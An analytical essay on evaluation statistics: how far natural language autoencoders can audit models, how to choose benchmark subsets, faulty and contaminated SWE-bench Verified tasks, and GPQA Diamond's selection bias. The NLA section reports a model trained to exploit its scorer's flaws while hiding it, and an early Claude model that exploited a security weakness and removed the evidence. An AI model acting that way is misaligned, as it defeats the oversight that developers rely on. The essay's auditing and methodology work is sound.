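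False alarms matter too. In the control set of real coding sessions, the method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, or 4%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat this rate as an approximate noise floor and report that 10 of the 16 evaluations exceed 5%. But the Wilson interval for 2 out of 50 runs from about 1% to 13.5%, so the true false-alarm rate could be well above 5%. An evaluation with a measured rate of 6% or 10% is therefore not clearly different from ordinary use.

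Both flagged sessions were conversations about designing evaluations, so one could argue for excluding them. That would leave 0 out of 48, but the interval would still reach 7.4%. Checking 50 tokens per transcript also gives errors more chances to occur. If one explanation in 1,000 wrongly mentions a test, about 5% of transcripts will contain at least one such error.

The higher rates are more convincing. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations on the company's chat site. Both figures are above the top of the interval for the coding sessions, which resemble coding tests more closely than general chat does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise using the measure only to compare conditions. A rate of 20%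 does not mean that the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time.

### An auditing task with baselines

The most complete experiment supports the claim that NLAs are useful. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. The training produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an AI agent different sets of tools and asked it to find the motive behind the habits.

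Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, according to Anthropic, compared with less than 3% for agents without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same general data did not reliably help. NLAs also improved the success rate of agents with access to all of the training data. But when agents could search only the pretraining documents, where the fictional research behind the motive appeared, searching worked well and the NLA added nothing. NLAs also did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found.

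This is a proper comparison with and without the tool, on a task with a known answer. But the agents with NLAs failed more than five-sixths of the time, and the result covers only one artificial model. The team read activations at a layer where earlier work had located the relevant concept. NLA descriptions of a later layer included specific habits but not the motive. An auditor with a new model would not know in advance which layer to use.

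The experiment cannot separate the two sources of knowledge that Li and colleagues distinguished. The verbaliser began as a copy of the altered model, so it had already learned about the fictional research and might have mentioned it whatever activation it received. This matters little to an auditor who wants to find the motive, but it matters for the claim that the text describes the activation. A simple control would be to feed activations from an unaltered Haiku 3.5 to the same verbaliser and count how often its text still mentioned the motive.

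### Predicting ordinary behaviour

Later tests on behaviour that nobody had planted are less encouraging. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviour from open models and found which prompt changes would alter it. For example, Gemma misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

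They then asked an AI agent to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. One version of the agent saw only the transcript, while others could also use an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder. None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two target models or any of the three agent families. The tools misled the agent about as much as they helped it. NLA explanations usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

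In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood found a similar gap in two released NLAs. He asked the target models survey questions with and without pressure, such as a statement that most people had chosen option C. He then used a simple classifier to predict three things from the NLA explanations. It scored at least 0.98 on the model's answer, where chance is 0.5, and 0.81 and 0.92 on the direction of the pressure in the cases he could measure, but only 0.58 to 0.60 on whether the pressure had changed the answer. A linear probe on the same activations did better, so the explanations had left out information that the activations contained.

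Sood also tested the kind of language-model judge that many NLA evaluations rely on. He added the same unusual word to every explanation where the pressure had worked and to none of the others. When asked which of two explanations came from a case where the pressure had worked, the judge failed to use the word as a clue. A judge's failure to find information in an explanation is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent.

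More training may not close these gaps. Bazzani and Mossing followed several abilities over 500 training steps. All improved at first, but some, including identifying a text's period and mentioning a method for solving a mathematics problem, then declined while reconstruction kept improving. Performance on their test of whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer did not improve after the first 100 steps. They suggest that activations may carry little information about what the model would have done under other conditions. If so, no verbaliser could supply that information, and researchers would have to change the prompt and observe the model's response.

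### Which claims stand

Bazzani and Mossing report that developers now commonly use NLAs to audit models before release. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers used them to find cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned. When an early version of Claude Mythos Preview exploited a security weakness and removed the evidence, the explanations described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. Anyone who read the transcript might have guessed the same motive, so the explanation adds little unless a separate experiment supports it.

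An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run one on more than roughly 10,000 tokens of transcript. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. This made fabricated facts easier to detect, up to the length of the fabricated passage, but made secret words harder to detect. The best way to sample a transcript therefore depends on whether the auditor expects a brief signal or a sustained one.

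Some claims about NLAs have good support. They convey the general content of an activation, and they can reveal information that the input text does not state, as with the secret words. They also helped an auditor find one planted motive. Anthropic advises reading the explanations for themes and confirming a finding independently before trusting it, which is sensible for these uses.

The evidence does not support treating individual sentences in these descriptions as reports of what a model believes or why it acted. Anthropic's announcement describes the method as "turning Claude's thoughts into text", which is a stronger claim than the paper's experiments support. Independent confirmation is also hardest to get where auditors most need it. Auditors can search the training data for mistranslated prompts, but Šekrst and Geld point out that a production model with a hidden aim has no planted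 answer to check against.

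## Testing on a small part of a benchmark to save cost

Many of the tests described so far covered only part of the available data because running them on all of it would have cost too much. People who evaluate language models have the same problem. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that running a single model on HELM, a large collection of tests, takes over 4,000 GPU hours, or more than $10,000 in fees. Researchers therefore often report results on a fraction of a benchmark, and they justify this in different ways.

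*From Chaos to Order* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests Atomic Reasoner on about 100 questions per benchmark and argues that the comparison is fair because every method answered the same questions. *ChartAct* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps 300 of its benchmark's 1,440 cases and shows that eight models score and rank almost exactly as they do on the full set. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (Gusev and Zaytsev, 2026) treats subset selection as a problem of preserving the order of models, and measures how well different selection rules do this. None of these papers is about explanation methods, but an author who explains 100 images out of 50,000 needs the same kind of justification.

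### The same 100 questions for every method

Atomic Reasoner guides a language model through small steps, such as collecting the premises of a problem or checking a hypothesis. Liu and colleagues compared it with seven other methods on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and logic. They drew most of their test subsets at random. They consider using the same subsets for all methods "sufficient to fairly demonstrate the performance improvements", and note that other papers do this.

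Using the same questions does stop one method from getting an easier set. But a fair comparison can still be too small to show which method is better. Suppose method A gets 70 of 100 questions right and method B gets 75:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 65 | 5 |
| A wrong | 10 | 20 |

The standard test for paired results like these is the McNemar test. It ignores the 85 questions on which the methods did equally well and looks only at the 15 discordant ones, which just one method got right. If the methods were equally good, each discordant question would be like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 5, in either direction:

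p = 2 × [C(15,0) + C(15,1) + … + C(15,5)] / 2¹⁵ ≈ 0.30

Here C(15,k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 15. Two equally good methods would produce a split this uneven about 30% of the time, so the result is very weak evidence that B is better. B would have to win at least 12 of the 15 discordant questions, a lead of at least nine points, to bring the p-value below 0.05.

Researchers can calculate how many questions they need before they start. If *d* is the real gap between the methods and *q* is the share of discordant questions, the approximate number for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 0.05 threshold is:

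n = (1.96√q + 0.84√(q − d²))² / d²

| Real gap | Discordant questions | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 15% | about 470 |
| 5 points | 30% | about 940 |
| 10 points | 20% | about 155 |
| 20 points | 30% | about 57 |

With 100 questions, the exact test would detect the 5-point gap in the first row less than one time in five. Testing both methods on the same questions still helps a lot. Detecting this gap with a separate random set for each method would have taken about 1,250 questions per method.

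Liu and colleagues tested each method with two language models on five benchmarks, which gives ten comparisons between Atomic Reasoner and its best rival. Only two gaps are larger than five points. Both are on BBH, a collection of difficult language and logic tasks, where Atomic Reasoner led by 5.5 points with one model and 9.8 with the other. A rival scored higher in four of the other eight comparisons.

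Even the 9.8-point lead is hard to judge from the percentages alone. A 10-point lead on 100 questions has a p-value of about 0.04 if the discordant questions split 15 to 5, but about 0.10 if they split 20 to 10. Liu and colleagues report no significance test, but their supplementary materials include the results for individual questions that a reader would need to run one.

They also ran every test three times and averaged the results to reduce statistical error. Averaging reduces the error from randomness in the models' answers but not the error from the choice of questions, so three runs on 100 questions are not equivalent to one run on 300. The right analysis would average the three runs for each question first and then compare the methods across the 100 questions.

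Liu and colleagues encourage other researchers to adopt their subsets as a standard. That would make papers easier to compare, but any peculiarity of those 100 questions would affect every paper that used them.

### Coverage of rare categories

A subset can be fair to every method and large enough for a precise comparison, but still leave out part of the benchmark. If a category makes up 1% of the questions, a random draw of 100 will miss it about 37% of the time, and the results will then provide no information about that category.

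The mix of categories can also determine which method ranks first. In *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 14 detectors of machine-written text on the same 32,000 texts. A detector called Rank came first on scientific abstracts but tenth on customer reviews. DetectGPT came first overall but eighth on the abstracts. A subset consisting mostly of abstracts would have given a misleading ranking, even with all 14 detectors tested on the same texts.

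Stratified random sampling addresses this problem by dividing the benchmark into categories and drawing questions at random from each one. MMLU, a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions, covers 57 subjects. If the subjects were equally large, a simple random sample of 100 questions would miss about ten of them. Maia Polo and colleagues describe a version of stratified sampling, proposed for HELM by an earlier team, in which the number of questions per category differs by at most one. With 100 questions, every MMLU subject would get one or two.

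Drawing the same number of questions from each subject suits MMLU because its overall score weights every subject equally. If a score counts every question equally, researchers should either draw from each category in proportion to its size or reweight the results afterwards. Stratifying also makes the overall score more precise when some categories are harder than others, because every draw contains the same mix of categories. But one or two questions per subject are far too few to measure how well a model knows that subject.

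### Subsets that predict the full score

A more ambitious approach uses the results of earlier models to choose questions that predict a new model's score on the whole benchmark. Maia Polo and colleagues adapted one such procedure from earlier work:

1. Collect the results of many models that have already answered every question.
2. Describe each question by the list of models that got it right.
3. Group questions with similar lists into, say, 100 clusters.
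4. Keep the question closest to the centre of each cluster.
5. Test the new model on those 100 questions, and weight each answer by the share of the benchmark's questions in its cluster.

Their preferred version uses item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing. It assumes that the chance of a language model answering a question correctly is:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α·θ + β))

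Here θ is a list of the model's abilities, α describes how much the question depends on each ability, and β sets the question's difficulty. Maia Polo and colleagues estimated α and β for every question from earlier models and clustered the questions by those values. They then estimated a new model's θ from its 100 answers, predicted its answers to the remaining questions, and combined these predictions with the weighted score.

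On MMLU, this method estimated the accuracy of recent models to within about 2 percentage points on average. A simple random sample of 100 questions would typically be off by about 4 points for a model that gets 70% right. Maia Polo and colleagues warn that errors could grow if new models fail easy questions while answering hard ones, or if abilities improve quickly. They recommend updating the subsets regularly with data from newer models.

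Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with results from at least 84 models on each. In one experiment, they chose at random which models to learn from and which to predict. In another, they learned from the weaker half of the models and predicted the scores of the top 30%. This is closer to how people use benchmarks, because new models are often better than the old ones. The table shows the average error in percentage points for five of the methods:

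| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random sample with regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Clusters with a weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| tinyBenchmarks method | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Random sample with corrected predictions | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The regression learns from earlier models how answers to the sampled questions relate to the full score. For models similar to those, it reduced the error by 37% on average across the benchmarks and did better than most methods that choose their questions carefully. For stronger models, its error was about three times that of a plain average, mainly because it had learned the relationship from weaker models. Quadrupling the number of questions barely helped, since more questions don't correct that relationship.

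The method from *tinyBenchmarks* held up much better, with an error close to that of the plain average. This is compatible with the good results Maia Polo and colleagues reported for recent models, because the newest models in their test were not necessarily stronger than all the earlier ones.

Only the method in the last row reliably improved on random sampling for stronger models. It predicts the new model's result on each question from the results of earlier models, and uses the predictions only to adjust the plain average:

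estimate = average on the sample + (1 − n/N) × (average prediction for untested questions − average prediction for the sample)

Here n is the number of questions tested and N is the size of the benchmark. Suppose a new model gets 80% of the sample right, and the predictions average 74% on the sample but 70% on the untested questions. The sample was probably easier than the rest, so for a large benchmark the estimate falls to about 76%. Poor predictions tend to be equally poor on both sets of questions, so their errors largely cancel. The improvement was modest, though, and almost disappeared with 200 questions.

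Zhang and colleagues also state that no method beats a random sample twice as large. In their averages, this holds only for stronger models. For similar models, regression on 50 questions had an average error of 2.9 points, compared with 3.3 for the plain average on 100 questions.

A wider range of earlier models may help. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, a 2026 paper on choosing predictive questions, divided the range of full-benchmark scores into ten equal bins and drew the earlier models from all of them. But no such procedure can include models stronger than the best existing one.

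### The 300 cases in ChartAct

ChartAct tests whether models can answer questions about interactive charts, for example by hovering over a bar to reveal its value. Each of its 1,440 questions appears in two versions, with the chart either alone on a page or inside a dashboard. To limit the cost of testing expensive models, Huang and colleagues chose 300 cases for each version.

They first ran eight cheaper pilot models on everything. A search program then looked for the 300 cases that minimised a weighted sum of four differences between the subset and the full set:

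L = 5.0 × difference in each model's accuracy + 2.0 × difference in the gaps between models + 2.0 × difference in the mix of difficulty + 1.2 × difference in the mix of chart types

The program built the subset one case at a time, then tried up to 25,000 random swaps and kept those that reduced L. To validate the subset, Huang and colleagues compared accuracy on it with accuracy on the full set. The average error was 0.06 percentage points for the standalone charts and 0.13 for the dashboards, and the models ranked in the same order on both sets.

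But the models in this comparison were the same eight pilot models that the program had used to choose the cases. One case out of 300 changes a model's accuracy by 0.33 points, so the program had matched most of the pilot models about as closely as 300 cases allow. By comparison, a random sample of 300 would typically be off by about 2 points for a model that gets half the questions right. The tiny errors show that the search worked, but they provide almost no evidence about how accurate the subset is for other models.

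Huang and colleagues then used the subset to test Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which they had kept out of the selection so that the subset would not be tailored to them. However, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 84.5% on average, far above the best pilot model's 66.0%. The search could match the number of cases that every pilot model failed, but it could not identify which of those a stronger model would solve. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the most similar approach, a weighted average of clustered questions, did slightly worse than random sampling for stronger models.

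ChartAct's main conclusion still holds, because an error of a few points would not erase a lead of 18.5 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 46.0% is too close to the 47.5% that a pilot model scored on the full set to say which is better. The program chose different cases for the two versions, so the 1.7-point drop in Claude Opus 4.7's score on dashboards is a difference between scores on different questions. If the subsets behave like random samples, that drop has a margin of error of about 5 points. Huang and colleagues warn against treating it as a paired comparison, which would have been possible if both versions had used the same 300 questions.

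The researchers could validate their subset better without any new model runs. They could choose the cases using seven of the eight pilot models, measure the error on the eighth, and repeat this for each model in turn. Leaving out the strongest model would be the most informative of these tests. Zhao and colleagues' subset would benefit from the same kind of test, because they used results from 14 detectors to choose 2,088 of their texts and then reported how well the subset preserved the performance of those same 14.

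### Preserving the order of models

Gusev and Zaytsev study which few datasets from a multi-dataset benchmark would give the same ranking of models as the whole collection, a property they call rank preservation. They rank all the models on each dataset, then average each model's ranks across all the datasets to get the full ranking. They do the same for a subset and compare the two rankings using several measures, including the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when the order is identical.

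Their selection rules use only descriptions of the datasets, such as size or average text length, not the results of the models being ranked. This avoids ChartAct's problem of using the same results for selection and validation. One rule, farthest-first, begins with the most unusual dataset and keeps adding whichever one is least similar to those already chosen. Another groups the datasets into clusters and takes the most typical member of each. The baseline is random selection.

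A single subset might do well by luck, so the protocol repeats the selection many times:

1. Draw 80% of the datasets at random.
2. Use one of the rules to choose between 2 and 20 datasets from that pool.
3. Rank the models on the chosen datasets and compare the result with the full ranking.
4. Repeat this 200 times, and report the average and the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

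Gusev and Zaytsev call this bootstrap aggregation, although they draw items without replacement, unlike the usual bootstrap. The intervals show how much the quality of a subset depends on which datasets are available.

The correlations in the following table are averages over all subset sizes from 2 to 20. The last two columns show the median number of datasets needed to reach a correlation of 0.90, among the combinations of rule and description that reached it. For the cautious figure, the lower end of the interval must reach 0.90, not just the average.

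| Field | Datasets | Models | Random choice | Best other rule | Datasets needed, on average | Datasets needed, cautiously |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time series | 112 | 35 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 5 | 11 |
| Language | 57 | 31 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 5.5 | 12 |
| Recommender systems | 30 | 9 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 15 | More than 20 |

Careful selection helped in the first two fields, but random choice already did well. For recommender systems, no selection rule beat random choice on this measure, probably because the available descriptions don't capture what makes one model better than another. Gusev and Zaytsev tested this explanation on artificial data. Farthest-first selection nearly halved the error in the models' ranks when the descriptions reflected what determined the ranking, but barely improved on random choice when the descriptions were mostly noise.

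The paper's significance tests are less informative than they look. For recommender systems, clustering reduced the average error in rank by only about 0.05 places, but the p-value was below 10⁻¹⁹. The test compares 200 trials that all reuse the same 30 datasets, so running more trials would lower the p-value without adding evidence about other datasets.

A high correlation can also hide mistakes at the top of the ranking, which is often the part readers care about most. On the language tasks, farthest-first produced a better overall order than random choice, but it averaged 0.44 rather than 0.64 on a measure that rewards putting the best model first. Clustering did better than random choice on both overall order and this measure. Even a subset that preserves the ranking may misrepresent the gaps between models, for example by exaggerating a small lead.

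### When a subset is enough

A subset is easiest to defend when the effect is large. If one method beats another by 20 points, testing both on the same 60 or so questions will usually reveal the gap, but a 5-point gap calls for several hundred. If that is too expensive, the paper can still report the gap with its interval and state that the data don't show which method is better.

Stratified random sampling is the safest selection rule because it doesn't depend on how similar new models are to old ones. Researchers should fix the categories and the number of questions before they see any results. The 2026 paper *Random Is Almost Enough?* describes random sampling as often strong but unstable, meaning that a single sample can be unrepresentative. Drawing a second sample is an inexpensive way to check whether a conclusion depends on the first.

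It also helps to run at least one or two methods on the full benchmark, including one that is close to the best. If the gap between two methods on the full set is very different from their gap on the subset, the subset is unreliable. This check only works if the questions were chosen without using those methods' results. Predictive subsets are useful for frequent, rough checks, such as monitoring a model during training, when the new model resembles the earlier ones, but they are a poor basis for claiming that a new model is the best so far.

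The same reasoning applies to a paper that compares two heat-map methods on 100 ImageNet photographs. Both methods should explain the same photographs, and the analysis should use the difference between their scores on each one. If an erasure test only gives a pass or a fail, the McNemar test applies. If it gives a number, the photographs needed for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference *d* are roughly:

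n = (2.8 × s / d)²

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences between the two methods. If s is 0.2, then 100 photographs are enough to detect an average difference of about 0.06, but detecting a difference of 0.02 would take nearly 800.

A sample of 100 can't cover ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the authors should stratify by a few broader properties that might affect the explanations, such as whether the classifier's prediction is right. Suppose they draw 50 photographs with right predictions and 50 with wrong ones, and a method passes on 72% of the first group and 40% of the second. If the classifier is right on 80% of all photographs, the estimate for the whole dataset is 0.8 × 72 + 0.2 × 40, or about 66%, rather than the plain average of 56%. As in the user studies, the authors should also report the two groups separately.

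Predictive subsets are rarely an option here because they require results from many earlier explanation methods on every photograph. It is more realistic to run both methods on the entire validation set for one small network and use the 100 photographs only for the larger networks.

To support a claim about images in general, the authors could draw 20 images from each of five datasets instead of 100 from one. They would then see whether one method does better on all five or only on ImageNet. With s at 0.2, however, they could detect a difference within a single dataset only if it was about 0.13 or more.

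## SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond: subsets selected for quality

Researchers also remove questions from a benchmark because they think those questions are bad. This can make the scores more meaningful, but it also changes the target population, because the remaining questions differ from the removed ones. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, both came with a stated reason for the selection and became standard tests of new language models.

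### From 90,000 code changes to 500 tasks

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the *SWE-bench* benchmark from real repairs to 12 popular Python projects. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) and kept accepted ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each repair, and kept it as a task only if it made at least one failing test pass. A model receives the issue report and the old code, and writes a fix without seeing the tests. The fix counts as correct if those failing tests now pass and the tests that already passed still do. The best model in 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

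The tests caused problems because developers had written them to check one particular repair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives the example of a report that a function ignored one of its settings. To pass, a fix had to produce a warning with the exact wording the developers had chosen in a discussion the model couldn't see. Other reports were too vague to define a correct fix, and some tests failed because of the software environment, whatever the model wrote.

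OpenAI recruited 93 developers to review tasks drawn at random from the benchmark. Each task went to three developers, who rated from 0 to 3 how vague its report was and how likely its tests were to reject a valid fix. OpenAI removed the task if any of the three gave a rating of 2 or 3, or flagged another major problem. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague reports and 61.1% for unfair tests. Many tasks had both faults, and OpenAI removed 68.3% in total.

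| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Pull requests collected | about 90,000 |
| Tasks in SWE-bench | 2,294 |
| Tasks reviewed | 1,699 |
| Tasks that passed the review | about 540 |
| Tasks in SWE-bench Verified | 500 |

For the final 500, OpenAI included as many of the longest tasks as possible and drew the rest at random.

The exclusion rule is deliberately strict. If each reviewer wrongly flags 10% of sound tasks, and the reviewers' mistakes are independent, the rule removes 27% of the sound tasks. Losing them is reasonable when the goal is a cleaner subset, but it means that 68.3% is not an estimate of how much of SWE-bench is faulty.

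### Why the scores doubled

GPT-4o scored 16% on SWE-bench and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, although the model was the same. If the 500 tasks are typical of those that passed the review, GPT-4o must have solved about 8% of the tasks that didn't pass:

0.317 × 33.2% + 0.683 × 8% ≈ 16%

A model that scores 33% on the subset could therefore be only as good as one that scores 16% on the full benchmark. Comparing them requires running both on the same tasks.

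The review also removed long tasks more often than short ones. The developers estimated that 22.2% of the reviewed tasks would take an experienced engineer at least an hour, but only 45 such tasks are in the subset. The review kept about 12% of these long tasks and about 37% of the others. To check whether this explained the higher scores, OpenAI compared tasks of similar estimated length. Scores rose within these groups too, as expected if the review had removed impossible tasks. But the groups are broad, so the review may also have favoured the easier tasks within each one.

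Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, point out that engineers often have to work from vague requests, which the review was designed to exclude. Nearly half the tasks come from Django, a web framework. A score on the subset is evidence about small, clearly described repairs to well-known Python projects, not about programming in general.

### The audit of 138 tasks

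By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, and progress had slowed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) investigates whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations or to flaws in the tasks. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every flaw they reported.

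The audit found serious faults in 82 of the tasks it covered (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need, such as a helper function named `get_annotation`. In 26, the tests checked for behaviour that the task description didn't mention. One of these tasks came from a pull request that resolved three issues, but the task description covered only one. The other seven had various faults.

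All 82 tasks had passed the 2024 review, in which any one of three developers could have removed them. The faults were probably easier to see in 2026, when reviewers could look at reasonable fixes that the tests had rejected.

Let *a* be the share of the benchmark that OpenAI audited, and *b* the share of the audited tasks that were faulty. If the engineers judged those tasks correctly, the faulty share of the whole benchmark is at least *ab*. It can't be more than it would be if every unaudited task were faulty:

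ab ≤ faulty share ≤ ab + (1 − a)

Here *a* is 138/500, or 27.6%, and *b* is 59.4%. At least 16.4% of the benchmark is therefore faulty. The audit alone can't rule out a share as high as 88.8%, though that is not a realistic estimate.

OpenAI audited tasks that o3 often failed. Unfair tests are one cause of failure, so faults should be more common among these tasks than among the rest. Applying the 59.4% to all 500 tasks would therefore probably overstate the number of faulty tasks, at 297. If *a* is the audited share of the benchmark, *b* is the faulty share of the audited tasks, and *c* is the faulty share of the rest, then the faulty share of the whole benchmark is *ab* + (1 − *a*)*c*. With *c* at 5%, for example, 20% of the benchmark would be faulty.

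Engineers could estimate *c* by checking a small random sample of the other 362 tasks. If they checked 50 and found two faulty, the Wilson interval for *c* would run from about 1% to 13.5%. The faulty share of the whole benchmark would then be between about 17% and 26%.

Brand and Denain had made a lower estimate in 2025. They identified 85 tasks that none of the five leading systems had solved, checked 40 of them, and judged 14 invalid. They extended that rate to the rest of the 85, and then to tasks that only one or two systems had solved, and estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark was invalid. Their audit alone established a minimum of 2.8%, or 14 of the 500 tasks. Their estimate included no faults among tasks that three or more systems had solved, and the two teams may have applied different standards.

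An audit of failures mostly finds faults that make scores too low. Tests can also be too lenient and accept a bad fix, but tasks with that fault are more likely to be among those o3 solved, which OpenAI didn't audit. The evaluation group METR (2026) studied lenient tests by asking project maintainers to review fixes that had passed. The maintainers would have rejected many of them. METR assumed that every fix that failed the tests was bad, partly because developers had screened the tests in 2024. OpenAI's audit, published two weeks earlier, is evidence against that assumption for dozens of tasks.

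### Models that had seen the answers

OpenAI also found contamination, which means that models had encountered the tasks or their solutions during training. The developers who reviewed the tasks in 2024 checked the reports and tests, but their review couldn't prevent contamination because the code was already public. OpenAI warned at the time that models were likely to have seen the code.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only` that wasn't in the issue report. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

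To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about every task, for up to 15 turns each. All three reproduced the original repair or exact details of the report for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID. GPT-5 had been given the solutions and might have revealed them, so another model checked the strongest cases for hints. OpenAI didn't publish the number of contaminated tasks. The experiment shows that each model had been trained on some of the benchmark, but not how much this raised its score.

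Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, come closer to measuring the effect. They renamed files and functions, reordered and rewrote code without changing what it did, and reworded the issue reports. The scores of four models on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. As a control, they made the same kinds of changes to tasks created after the models' release, and scores there did not fall. This is good evidence that the models relied partly on familiarity, though they could have been familiar with famous projects in general rather than with the solutions to these tasks.

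Contamination makes the faulty tests more harmful, because a model that has memorized the name of a helper function can pass a test that rejects an equally good fix from a model that hasn't. If the 82 faulty tasks were impossible without such memorized details, an uncontaminated model could score at most 83.6%.

### Where SWE-bench Verified stands

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and urged other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in July after a similar audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks, and engineers judged 249 of those faulty. That is 87% of the flagged tasks, but OpenAI reported it as 34.1% of the benchmark, which is *ab* in the formula above. A separate review by AI agents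 and a researcher found 200 faulty tasks, or 27.4%, and OpenAI estimates that about 30% are faulty overall.

Other organisations still use SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-bench website still listed it in 2026. Epoch AI, a research group, labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* results page but still publishes scores. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that AI companies have continued to report coding scores with footnotes about memorisation. He also criticises OpenAI for not publishing its verdict on each task. Without those verdicts, nobody outside the company can recalculate a model's score with the 82 faulty tasks removed.

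Epoch AI gives a good example of justifying a further exclusion. It leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its computers, and calculates that this can change a score by at most 3.2 percentage points, if a model solves all of the other tasks and none of the 16. For GPT-5 Mini, the exclusion changes a published score from 59.9% to 59.8%.

### GPQA Diamond and its human scores

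GPQA, created by Rein, Hou and colleagues, is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry. Its main set has 448 questions. The Diamond subset consists of the 198 on which experts in the field agreed with the official answer and most of the skilled non-experts got it wrong, even with access to the web. The experts' agreement suggests that the official answer is right, and the non-experts' failure suggests that searching the web isn't enough to answer the question. These are good reasons to test models on the subset, but because the experts' and non-experts' answers were used to select the questions, they can't also fairly measure how well people do on them.

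Suppose an expert has a 65% chance of answering any question correctly. Two experts will both be right on about 42% of the questions. If the subset contains only those questions, the recorded expert accuracy is 100%, but new experts would still score 65%. Now suppose experts have a 90% chance on half the questions and a 40% chance on the other half. The recorded accuracy would again be 100%, but the selected questions would be easier for experts than the full set, and new experts would score about 82% on them.

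The same problem makes non-experts look worse than they are. If three people guess at random among four options, each will be right 25% of the time, but on the questions that at most one of them got right, their recorded accuracy is about 17%. The selection therefore exaggerates the gap between experts and non-experts by raising the experts' recorded accuracy and lowering the non-experts'.

According to labindex.pages.dev, a website that collects benchmark results, experts scored 65% on a wider set of GPQA questions and 81.3% on Diamond. The Diamond figure is below 100% presumably because an expert who recognised their mistake afterwards could still count as agreeing with the official answer.

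The fairest way to measure human performance is to recruit new people. To test its model o1, OpenAI asked other experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions. They scored just under 70%, according to an article quoted by Human Progress, while o1 scored 78%. OpenAI could therefore say that o1 had beaten the experts, although its score was below the 81.3% recorded for the original ones. The 11-point difference between the two groups isn't a reliable estimate of the selection bias, since one group may have been better than the other.

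The bias no longer affects whether the best models outscore experts. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives a top score of 96.3%, for GPT-6 Astra, and the company now lists the test among its legacy evaluations. The same page says experts score 65% and non-experts 34% on Diamond, but those figures appear to be for the wider set of questions.

### Studying only the prompts a model gets right

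GPQA Diamond's human scores and the 59.4% fault rate both come from selection on outcomes, which means choosing items by a result that the study then measures, or by something closely related to it. Such selection can also distort comparisons between models. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) presents 100 programming tasks chosen because they are difficult for current leading models. Suppose that two models each solve half of a large pool of tasks, and that their successes are independent. If a researcher keeps only the tasks that model A failed, A scores 0% and B still scores about 50%. A benchmark built this way can be useful for measuring later progress, but it is unfair to the models used to select the tasks.

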